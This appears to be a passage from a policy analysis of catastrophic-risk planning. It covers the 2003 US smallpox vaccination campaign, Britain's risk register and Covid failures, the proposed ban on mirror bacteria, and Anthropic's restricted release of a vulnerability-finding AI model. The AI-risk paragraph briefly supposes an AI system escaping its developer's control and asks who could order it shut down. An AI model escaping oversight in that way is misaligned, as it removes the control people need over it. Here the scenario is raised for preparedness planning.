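The government's plans grew quickly during 2002. In June the CDC's vaccine advisers, who judged the risk of an attack to be low, recommended vaccinating only special response teams, perhaps 20,000 people. By October they had agreed to vaccinating about 500,000 hospital workers. On 13 December Bush announced a larger programme. About 500,000 military personnel would have to take the vaccine, and about the same number of civilian health workers could volunteer for it. A second stage would offer it to as many as 10 million health workers, police officers and firefighters.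 Bush said he had no information that an attack was imminent. He did not recommend the vaccine for the general public, although adults who insisted could get it.

Civilian vaccination began on 24 January 2003, six days before the journal published Bozzette and colleagues' model. By the end of the year, 39,213 civilians had taken the vaccine, about 8% of the first-stage target. The second stage never properly started.

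Heart problems did much to stop the campaign. Doctors had expected the vaccine to cause rashes and, very rarely, inflammation of the brain, but not inflammation of the heart. Between January and October 2003, health workers and others reported 822 adverse events among nearly 39,000 civilian vaccinations. One hundred of the events were serious, including 21 cases of inflammation of the heart or the membrane around it, ten heart attacks or similar events, and three deaths. Investigators did not establish that the vaccine caused the deaths, and some people the age of those vaccinated would have had heart attacks anyway. In March the CDC advised people with heart disease not to take the vaccine.

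The armed forces vaccinated about 450,000 people by the end of May and reported 37 cases of heart inflammation. This rate was lower than the civilian rate, possibly because the patients were younger and doctors looked for cases differently. At the civilian rate, vaccinating 10 million people would have caused about 5,400 cases. Most patients recover, so these cases would add little to a death count like the one Bozzette and colleagues used, but they are a harm that the model left out.

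Health workers also had their own reasons to refuse vaccination. A nurse in a town that terrorists would probably never attack bore the risk of the vaccine, while most of the benefit went to the country as a whole. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), by CDC researchers, considers the individual's decision using an example with a 1-in-10 risk of an attack that initially infects 1,000 people. In a country of 280 million, one person's chance of being among those first victims is 1 in 2.8 million, lower than the old estimates of the chance of dying from the vaccine. A nurse's risk is higher than the average person's, but only if infected patients reach the nurse's hospital.

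The government did little at first to make up for this. It protected manufacturers and hospitals from lawsuits when the campaign began, but Congress did not create a compensation scheme for injured workers until April. By then many hospitals had declined to take part. No smallpox attack followed the invasion of Iraq in March, and the search teams later found no evidence that Iraq had kept the virus.

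The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, reviewed the campaign at the CDC's request. In January 2003 it recommended a pause after the first stage to study safety. In its final report, in 2005, it concluded that the government had never given health workers a clear reason for the programme, and that senior officials had apparently limited what the CDC could say in public. The Institute also criticised measuring readiness by the number of people vaccinated. A state could vaccinate hundreds of nurses and still have no workable plan for isolating patients or for vaccinating a city within days.

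The reviewers' criticism of secrecy applies even if the decision was right. A doctor who knew that the government feared a large attack might have volunteered. Without an estimate of the probability, health workers had to guess whether the danger exceeded the thresholds, and most behaved as if it did not.

### The vaccine stockpile

The government also bought vaccine to stockpile. In 2001 it had about 15 million doses, most of them decades old. Researchers found that diluted vaccine still worked, a manufacturer discovered tens of millions of forgotten doses in its freezers, and the government ordered more than 200 million new ones. Science News' *Vaccine for All?* reported during the 2002 debate that about 100 million doses were available and that there might be enough for the whole population by the end of the year.

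Stockpiled vaccine costs money, but it injures nobody unless it is used, so it avoids the main drawback of vaccinating people in advance. Officials could buy it without agreeing on whether an attack was 0.1% or 10% likely. A stockpile also makes ring vaccination more credible, because health workers can still vaccinate everyone if they can no longer trace contacts. Its value depends on delivering the vaccine within days, so the training and local planning of 2003 were useful even in places where few people had been vaccinated.

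The stockpile has since helped against mpox, a milder relative of smallpox that was not its planners' main concern. In June 2003 imported African rodents infected pet prairie dogs in the American Midwest with mpox, and dozens of people caught it from the prairie dogs. The CDC released smallpox vaccine, and 30 people received it. The government also paid to develop Jynneos, a safer vaccine for people with weakened immune systems, who could not take the older one. Regulators approved Jynneos for smallpox and mpox in 2019.

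Jynneos became the main vaccine against mpox when the disease spread through the United States in 2022, causing about 30,000 cases that year. At the start of the outbreak, the government had only about 2,400 usable doses in the country. It had let some 20 million doses expire and kept most of the replacement vaccine in bulk in Denmark, where a factory still had to put it into vials. People at risk queued for appointments during the first months, when vaccination would have done the most good.

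## British pandemic planning and the reasonable worst case

For each serious danger to the country, British officials write one scenario, called the reasonable worst case, and ask ministries, hospitals and local councils to prepare for it. By contrast, when the American government asked health workers to take the smallpox vaccine in 2003, it did not tell them how large an attack to expect. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency the country faced. When a coronavirus arrived in 2020, ministers abandoned the influenza plan almost at once.

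### How officials build the register

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other ministries, keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 it has also published a version called the National Risk Register. Each risk has a lead department. For pandemics, this is the Department of Health and Social Care, which writes the scenarios.

A government method paper for the 2019 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) later published, explains how officials chose the risks. They included an event only if there was a credible possibility that it would happen within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year or, for attacks, evidence that someone had the intent and capability and that the country was vulnerable. Officials could leave out a risk if its effects resembled those of a more likely one, or if they had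 too little evidence to assess it.

The department then wrote a challenging but plausible scenario, using precedents, data or intelligence. Because every risk had a reasonable worst case, officials would not compare a mild flood with a devastating terrorist attack. They scored the harm in each scenario from zero to five on indicators including deaths, evacuations, loss of power and water, economic cost and public outrage.

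The scoring is similar today. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) describes five levels of impact and five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, and malicious threats over two because those can change much faster. They plot each risk on a grid to help decide whether it needs its own plan or general preparations are enough. The 2026 register has 95 entries. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, "disease X", has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years, or roughly 1% to 6% a year.

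The grid is a coarse measure of expected harm. Two risks in the same likelihood band can differ fivefold in probability. The top impact score, five, has no upper limit, so a national power cut gets the same score as a disease that would kill most of the population. Officials can use the grid to sort ordinary emergencies, but not to show that one catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than another.

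### Planning for 750,000 deaths

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a senior official told him in a briefing note that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19, quotes the note in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024).

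Multiplying the 3% annual probability by the worst-case toll of 750,000 deaths gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, but this is misleading because the 3% is the chance of any pandemic, not just an extreme one. It came from the three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, none of which killed anything like 750,000 people in Britain. To judge how much to spend on the worst case, Hancock needed the probability of a pandemic that severe, which the note did not include.

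The UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of 2011, the government's plan, assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. For Britain's 2020 population of 67 million, that means up to 837,500 deaths. The strategy aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. About 35,000 people die in Britain in a normal three-week period, so mortuaries and crematoria would have had to handle 4 to 5.5 times the usual number.

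The 2011 strategy was not expected to prevent these deaths. It said that containing a new virus abroad or on arrival would almost certainly be impossible, and that local restrictions were unlikely even to buy time. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their daily lives, take basic precautions and follow voluntary advice. The government kept legal compulsion for extreme circumstances and had no plan for a lockdown.

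In October 2016 the government tested its pandemic arrangements in Exercise Cygnus. For three days about 950 people from ministries, the health service and local bodies acted out a severe influenza pandemic, starting in its seventh week. The organisers concluded that British plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had carried out fewer than half of the exercise's 22 recommendations, partly because many officials had moved to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

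Starting in the seventh week also limited what participants could learn from Cygnus. The virus was already widespread, so they practised rationing care and managing deaths, but not stopping an outbreak. Participants in Alice, a smaller exercise that year, did discuss quarantine and contact tracing for an imagined outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, but planners treated such diseases separately from pandemics.

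### A disease that fitted neither scenario

Officials wrote two reasonable worst cases for infectious disease, one for pandemic influenza and one for an outbreak of another new disease. The health department modelled the second on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003.

| Assessment | Influenza deaths | Influenza casualties | Deaths from another new disease | Casualties from another new disease |
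|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The influenza scenario assumed that nothing slowed the virus, while the SARS scenario assumed that basic contact tracing brought the new disease under control. Neither gave planners a reason to build a contact-tracing system big enough for a pandemic. Influenza planners expected little from contact tracing, and planners working from the SARS scenario needed to trace the contacts of only a few thousand patients.

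The scientific committee that advised on the second scenario had called such an outbreak likely but warned that it could not estimate its likelihood or impact any further. The department based its scenario on SARS anyway. For more than a decade, the government's risk assessments also mentioned a national plan for SARS. Hallett is not satisfied that the plan ever existed, because the government could not produce it.

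More than 235,000 deaths in the United Kingdom involved Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Even with lockdowns and vaccines, that was more than a thousand times the worst case for a new disease, though less than a third of the 820,000 deaths in the worst case for influenza. Planning for more deaths does not prepare a country for a smaller disaster that requires different equipment. People could spread the coronavirus without having symptoms, so health workers needed mass testing to find them, and planning for influenza deaths had not produced any tests.

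Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", and that officials had planned for the effects of a disease without properly considering how to stop it spreading. Hancock told her that this second failure was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. He had run the health department for a year and a half without correcting it, so he had a reason to blame the doctrine he inherited, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him. Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, agreed that the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but thought it also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

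Officials had heard this criticism before. In 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told Prime Minister David Cameron that departments used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He repeated the point to the Cabinet Office twice in 2014 and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

Planners had in effect set the share of harm averted in the break-even formula close to zero for any attempt to slow a pandemic, so such a measure could hardly ever be worth its cost, however likely or deadly the disease. They left response measures out of the influenza scenario because the effect would depend on the virus. An unmitigated scenario is a sensible baseline, but a minister choosing between measures also needs to see what happens when each one works well, works badly or fails.

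The planners also neglected the harm a response could do. George Osborne, Chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the Inquiry that the Treasury had never planned for asking the whole population to stay at home for months. As far as he knew, no other Western treasury had either. The British economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Hallett reports an estimate that Covid-19 will cost the government more than £376 billion.

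Suppose a pandemic costing £376 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a testing system built in advance would cut that cost by a tenth. The system would be worth up to £376 million a year, not counting the lives it saved. Ministers could have debated each of these numbers in 2018. Instead, they had to devise a lockdown during the emergency, with no guidelines on when to start one or what it should achieve.

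### The defence of a single benchmark

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. Her unit used the risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed, and expected to adapt them quickly to whatever happened. She said the unit lacked the staff to write several pandemic scenarios. A shared benchmark also lets a hospital and a council plan for the same number of patients and deaths without first agreeing on a forecast.

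Influenza was a reasonable choice for the main scenario. Experts across the Western world had advised that it was the greatest large-scale health danger, and Hallett thinks it still is. Some of the influenza preparations helped in 2020. Officials adapted a draft influenza bill into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week. Hospitals drew masks and gloves from the influenza stockpile, although it held no gowns. The scientists who advised the government on modelling influenza started work on the new virus.

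Several departments described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event too far outside experience for anyone to have foreseen. Hallett rejects this because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause dangerous outbreaks. She recommends considering a range of scenarios for each risk and giving less weight to likelihood, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had advised the government in September 2021.

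Her proposal would make planning more expensive, and giving less weight to likelihood brings back the problem Sunstein described, in which a society spends everything on its first few catastrophes. A planner can limit the expense by adding a scenario only when it would require different skills or equipment. The government would have learned little from planning for a second influenza pandemic with half as many deaths, but planning for a coronavirus that spread without symptoms would have exposed the lack of mass testing. Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser when the pandemic began, both favoured general capabilities that officials could combine as needed. Hammond had also wanted adaptable capabilities, but with a single scenario her unit had little chance to find out which ones were missing.

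### Reforms since the Inquiry's report

Hallett set a six-month deadline for replies to her July 2024 report, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. The British government replied in January 2025 and set out a wider programme, the Resilience Action Plan, in July 2025. So far, the government has changed its exercises and supervision more than the way it writes scenarios.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes three main exercise days involving ministries, the devolved governments, local emergency planners, businesses and charities. Early findings fed into a new Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in March 2026, with improvements planned up to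 2030. The Cabinet Office aims to publish a full report on the exercise in winter 2026. Officials also learned a good deal from Exercise Cygnus in 2016 but left much of the follow-up work undone, so Pegasus will be worth its cost only if the government acts on the results.

The government has only partly answered the criticism that it relied on one scenario. Its planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread, including touch and insect bites, but the 2026 register still has one reasonable worst case for each risk. Officials are reviewing the method so that they can consider several scenarios, and plan to make changes from 2027, more than five years after the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using more than one. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment HSRA 2025 edition* (2025), a new public document, also has a single reasonable worst case for each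 health hazard.

Hallett also criticised officials for treating emergencies one at a time, even though a pandemic can cause an economic crisis, which can then worsen healthcare. The UK Government reports that the Cabinet Office has since written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for when it will take charge. It has also mapped existing plans for knock-on effects to find gaps. If officials count the response itself as a possible cause of harm, this work should make it harder to overlook the consequences of measures such as lockdowns.

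Ministers chose milder organisational reforms than the Inquiry wanted. Hallett had recommended that departments stop leading preparations for emergencies that affect the whole of government. According to a parliamentary record published by Parallel Parliament (2026), the energy department still leads on a national power cut from assessment to recovery, although official crisis doctrine now gives the Cabinet Office an explicit leadership role in the gravest emergencies. The Inquiry also wanted an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness. Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026) records that the government chose to convene panels of outside experts instead. The Cabinet Office tried out the idea in December 2025. The panels may give frank advice, but they are convened by the ministry whose plans they examine, an arrangement that a statutory body could have avoided.

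The 2026 National Capabilities Assessment deals more directly with Hallett's criticism that officials assessed risks without checking whether the country had the people, equipment and money to deal with them. Officials compared 23 response capabilities with what the reasonable worst cases would require, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged their findings. If officials had done this honestly for influenza before 2020, they might have learned sooner that social care was close to its limits.

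They would probably not have discovered the lack of mass testing, because neither of their disease scenarios required it. Measuring capabilities against reasonable worst cases can show that a country is unready for the scenarios it chose, but not that those scenarios omit something. The assessment also focuses on response, whereas Hallett had asked for more attention to prevention. Its results are internal, so outsiders cannot check how large the gaps are or whether ministers have funded work to close them.

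### Artificial intelligence and the likelihood floor

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that officials kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chronic risks, such as climate change or antibiotic resistance, gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life, and officials assess them separately from sudden emergencies.

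The 2026 guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, but departments also have to consider how it could worsen acute events, for instance by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. This approach suits dangers that would arrive as a familiar kind of emergency. If someone used AI to help make a pathogen, doctors would still face an outbreak, and pandemic plans would apply.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method excludes the sudden and unfamiliar emergencies AI could cause because it has a short horizon, sets a likelihood floor and treats AI as a chronic risk. The paper notes that experts disagree enormously about when advanced AI will arrive, and that some forecasts put the danger well above a 1-in-100,000 chance.

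The objection to the two-year horizon is strong, although officials now apply that limit only to malicious threats and look five years ahead for accidents. Before 2019 the National Security Risk Assessment looked 20 years ahead. That year officials merged it with a separate five-year assessment of domestic emergencies, and the combined version looked only two years ahead when deciding which risks to include. As with missile defences, the warning has to come early enough to prepare, so even a five-year assessment is too short for preparations that take longer than five years.

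The numerical floor probably matters less for AI, because an AI catastrophe would easily exceed it if the forecasts that Mengesha and colleagues cite are right. Officials who distrust those forecasts could still exclude the danger under the 2019 rule for risks with too little evidence to assess. Under that rule, the less anyone knows about a new technology, the easier it is to leave out, even though ignorance can be a reason to prepare for more possibilities.

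However, the floor can exclude very large disasters whose expected toll is higher than that of risks it includes. An event with a 1-in-200,000 chance each year of killing all 67 million people in Britain would have an expected toll of 335 deaths a year, but it would fall below the 2019 floor. The SARS-like outbreak in the 2019 assessment would kill 200 people, so its expected toll would be lower even if it happened every year.

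There are two fair arguments for the floor. Nobody can tell a 1-in-200,000 chance from a 1-in-50,000 chance when the event has never happened, and hospitals cannot prepare for a disaster with no survivors. These arguments justify leaving such a disaster out of a hospital's emergency plan, but someone in government still has to consider how to prevent it. The government's 2026 guide describes the filter without a number, as the exclusion of "highly unlikely extremes".

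More immediately, the chronic label leads to an analysis of gradual change, which does not give officials the scenario they need to test capabilities against sudden emergencies. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, someone would need the authority to order computers shut down and the technical knowledge to find them. Plans for power cuts and pandemics do not specify who that would be. Mengesha and colleagues propose applying the capability assessment to AI, using scenarios chosen for variety rather than likelihood.

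## Mirror bacteria: a proposal to stop before the technology exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked governments and researchers to rule out creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of molecules that are mirror images of those in every known organism. They thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away, beyond the five years that British officials consider when they assess accidents for the risk register.

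Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms. They have the same parts in the same order, but one form cannot do the other's job. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, compares the two forms to gloves, since a left glove does not fit a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make many of these molecules in the opposite form. A mirror bacterium would be a complete cell of reversed molecules, able to reproduce. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), such a cell could never evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse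 all of a cell's molecules at once.

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and microbes that prey on them. If neither recognised a mirror bacterium, it could multiply inside people, animals and plants with little resistance, and spread outdoors like an invasive species. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the scientists thought that a hardy enough strain might thrive despite finding fewer nutrients it could use, because so little would kill it.

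### The warning in Science

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published the warning in Science as *Confronting risks of mirror life*. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. The signatories worked in nine countries, including China and the United States. They included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to two of the signatories writing for Think Global Health.

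Some signatories had spent years working toward mirror life. The geneticist George Church had promoted it in *Regenesis*, a book he wrote with Ed Regis. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that they expected it to be safe because it would not interact with other organisms. The 2024 group argued that this isolation would protect a mirror bacterium from whatever normally kills bacteria. Self-interest helps explain the Air Force's missile forecasts in the 1950s, but it cannot easily explain why scientists would ask for a ban on their own project. That makes them more credible, though they could still be wrong about the biology.

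In a 299-page technical report, the group concluded that mirror bacteria, if released, could plausibly cause lethal infections in many species and might drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction, which could disrupt whole ecosystems. David Relman, a Stanford immunologist who signed the warning, spoke of "a pandemic of unprecedented scale", according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. The biochemist Michael Kay, another signatory, was more guarded, saying that the group did not have enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience.

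Doctors would have few treatments, because most antibiotics are themselves handed and WHO expects only a few existing ones to work. Chemists could make mirror-image versions of the others far more easily than anyone could make a mirror bacterium, but the drugs would be much less effective in a patient whose immune system was not also fighting the infection. Researchers could probably develop a vaccine too, but they would have to produce and distribute it during an outbreak.

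Smallpox vaccine had to protect only humans. Nobody can vaccinate forests and wild animals against mirror bacteria, and WHO judges that protecting every species at risk would probably be impossible. The group considered releasing mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. They thought this might shrink the population of mirror bacteria but, in a passage the journalist Micah Hanks quotes, saw "little realistic prospect" of preventing the irreversible harm.

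They estimated that someone could build a mirror bacterium in 10 to 30 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that doing it within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion over about 13 years. *The Scientist* puts the cost much lower, at about half a billion dollars. *The Debrief* reported that experts thought a mirror bacterium possible "sometime within the next decade", treating the earliest date in the estimate as the latest.

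Two years after the warning, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still gives a range of ten to 30 years, but that could shorten. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had assembled a non-mirror synthetic cell from non-living components and that it could grow and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could also speed up the work considerably.

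### Why stopping early looks cheap

The main practical use suggested for mirror bacteria is making mirror-image drugs, and WHO thinks chemists could make enough of these drugs without the bacteria. Suppose that using the bacteria would have saved drug makers $10 billion in total, and that a release would do $10 trillion of damage, which is low for the disaster the scientists describe. By the break-even formula, a ban that removed half the danger would be worth its cost if a release was more than 0.2% likely. If so many laboratories ignored the ban that it removed only a hundredth of the danger, the threshold would be 10%.

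Preparing for a release is a poor substitute for prevention, because it would avert little of the damage. Wildavsky's alternative of learning from errors would be reckless with an organism that nobody could recall after its release. RAND's *Mirror Life* concludes that governments' usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing its harms as they appear would fail, and that prevention is the only reliable defence.

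Countries would also give up unusually little strategic advantage by delaying. Truman's advisers feared that delay would give the Soviet Union a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, but no country is known to be close to making a mirror bacterium, so none would lose a lead by stopping. A government that broke an agreement to stop would acquire an organism that could infect its own people and crops.

Some governments might disagree. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reprints the findings of a July 2026 RAND strategy, which warns that some people may pursue mirror life because they reject the scientific concerns or believe they could control it as a weapon. The strategy recommends that the United States approach China first, warning that an agreement confined to allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

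A ban may also become harder to agree on as the science advances. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, notes that scientists have already made several of the basic parts, and that further progress could lower the cost and let more people attempt the whole organism. By then, more laboratories might also have money and careers invested in the work. Governments can therefore stop the work most easily now, when they also have the least evidence that the danger is real.

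### Untested biology and an uncertain line

According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing, some researchers, whom it does not name, think it is too early to sound an alarm about something that may not be feasible. There are biological grounds for doubt. British science advisers have said that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a secondary account in Russian.

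The British government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting on mirror life in January 2025. According to the meeting's notes, quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, many of the risks will remain poorly understood unless someone creates it. Researchers can test how immune cells react to single mirror molecules, but not how a living population would behave in soil or in a lung. The 2024 group's condition for lifting the ban, compelling evidence of safety, may therefore be impossible to meet. That burden of proof is tolerable for an organism with few uses, but it would be hard to defend for a more valuable technology.

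A badly drawn ban could also block useful chemistry. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and a drug for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands is built almost entirely from them. The 2024 group did not want to stop such work. The dispute is over how early to intervene, because some of the techniques that could lead to a mirror cell also help chemists make drugs. If governments prohibit only the finished organism, they protect that research but may act too late. An earlier limit leaves a wider safety margin but blocks more of the research. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, favours a few narrow red lines over a sweeping framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The Straits Times article, by organisers of a conference in Singapore, recommends closer scrutiny at each stage.

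Enforcement would be harder than for a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which other countries could probably have detected from far away. The RAND analysts expect few reliable warning signs of a mirror-life project. For now, the likely size of such a project offers some protection, since a programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars needs funders and many skilled staff. According to the British meeting's notes, existing disease surveillance would also miss a mirror organism. A new detection test would be a sensible precaution, but it would limit the damage only if the authorities could still contain what they found.

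The Congressional Research Service says an American moratorium could encourage scientists to move abroad. The Hoover Institution warns more generally that a United States that "rides the brakes" on biotechnology will not lead the field. This is a serious objection to broad restrictions, but a weaker one to a ban on mirror bacteria, because a rival that created the bacteria first would gain very little.

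### The gain-of-function pause of 2014–2017

An earlier American restriction on biology research had greater drawbacks. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily, often to learn which changes make it dangerous. After two teams altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers agreed in 2012 to suspend such work for 60 days, but the suspension lasted about a year. In 2014 federal laboratories had a series of accidents involving anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House halted new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals.

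The pause affected 21 existing projects, and over the next three years the National Institutes of Health let ten of them go ahead. Some researchers wanted to adapt the MERS virus to mice, because ordinary mice do not catch it and scientists needed infected animals to test drugs and vaccines. Flu researchers argued that knowing which mutations were dangerous would help them spot a threatening strain in birds. Critics doubted that this knowledge was worth the risk of an accident, but the pause clearly held up some useful research.

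The funding pause also removed a smaller share of the danger. Influenza and coronaviruses evolve in animals whether or not anyone studies them, whereas mirror bacteria will exist only if someone makes them. A ban that every laboratory obeyed would eliminate the danger from mirror bacteria. The pause could reduce only the risk from laboratory work that the American government paid for. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one.

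*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by two founding members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, notes that well-informed people often could not agree about gain-of-function research because they were arguing about values. It proposes asking, before any such experiment, whether the work addresses a problem that people must solve to protect humanity from a significant threat. Adapting MERS to mice could plausibly meet that test, but building a mirror bacterium could not, based on WHO's account of the benefits.

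A technology is easier to give up when few people depend on it, its benefits are small or available by other means, a rival who pursues it would gain little, and funders can separate the dangerous work from the useful work. Mirror bacteria meet these conditions well, apart from the dispute over early-stage research. Gain-of-function research was harder to give up because by 2014 it already had laboratories, grants and possible medical uses, and some of its useful experiments were also dangerous.

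### Statements, meetings and one funding ban

Few biologists now defend creating mirror life. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the 2024 warning, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Participants at a biotechnology conference in 2025 signed a statement against it. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris that June and broadly agreed that self-regulation would not be enough. Meetings followed in Manchester in September 2025 and in Singapore a year later.

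Official bodies have mostly given advice. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the 2024 recommendations in September 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

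These endorsements are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them draw on the same technical report. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, an account of Japanese symposia, notes that the 2024 group set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion, and that the fund's deputy director organised a series of the international meetings. *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides from April 2025 hosted by the US National Academies, presents the group's own case and is not an academy finding. Governments would learn more from an independent team that set out to find flaws in the biology than from another statement of support.

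The firmest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026. It classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and forbids federal funding for it. Researchers or institutions that violate the policy can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

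The same policy bans funding for a much broader range of experiments on pathogens, which have drawn most of the criticism. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured tighter rules, says the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall fears that it will discourage all research on infectious disease. The government had already halted 40 projects in 2025, and they remain suspended. About half are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. By issuing the mirror-life ban separately, officials could have avoided tying it to restrictions that disrupt much more research.

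No country has passed a law against creating mirror life, according to Huxiu, and no international agreement forbids it. The American policy acknowledges that Congress would have to act before the government could stop all privately funded work. For now, the policy requires universities that receive federal research money to report privately funded work of this kind every year, and it strongly encourages but does not require them to have procedures for stopping that work.

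## Restricting AI models that can find and exploit software flaws

Mirror bacteria have so few uses that scientists could propose giving them up altogether. A tool that finds software flaws is harder to give up because defenders need it to repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting such flaws, and decided not to release it to the public. The company first gave it to selected organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had anything as good.

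### Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it and $4 million in donations to groups that help secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Much of the internet runs on such software, and volunteers maintain a lot of it.

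Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic's reason for limiting the release. The company claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also thought that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop customers from misusing such a model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

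In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools, so the programme reached only a small fraction. Starting with large suppliers made sense because one repair to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs it, but a school or small hospital outside the programme had to wait for its suppliers to fix their software.

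Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model and benefits from its reputation. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

### How quickly others catch up

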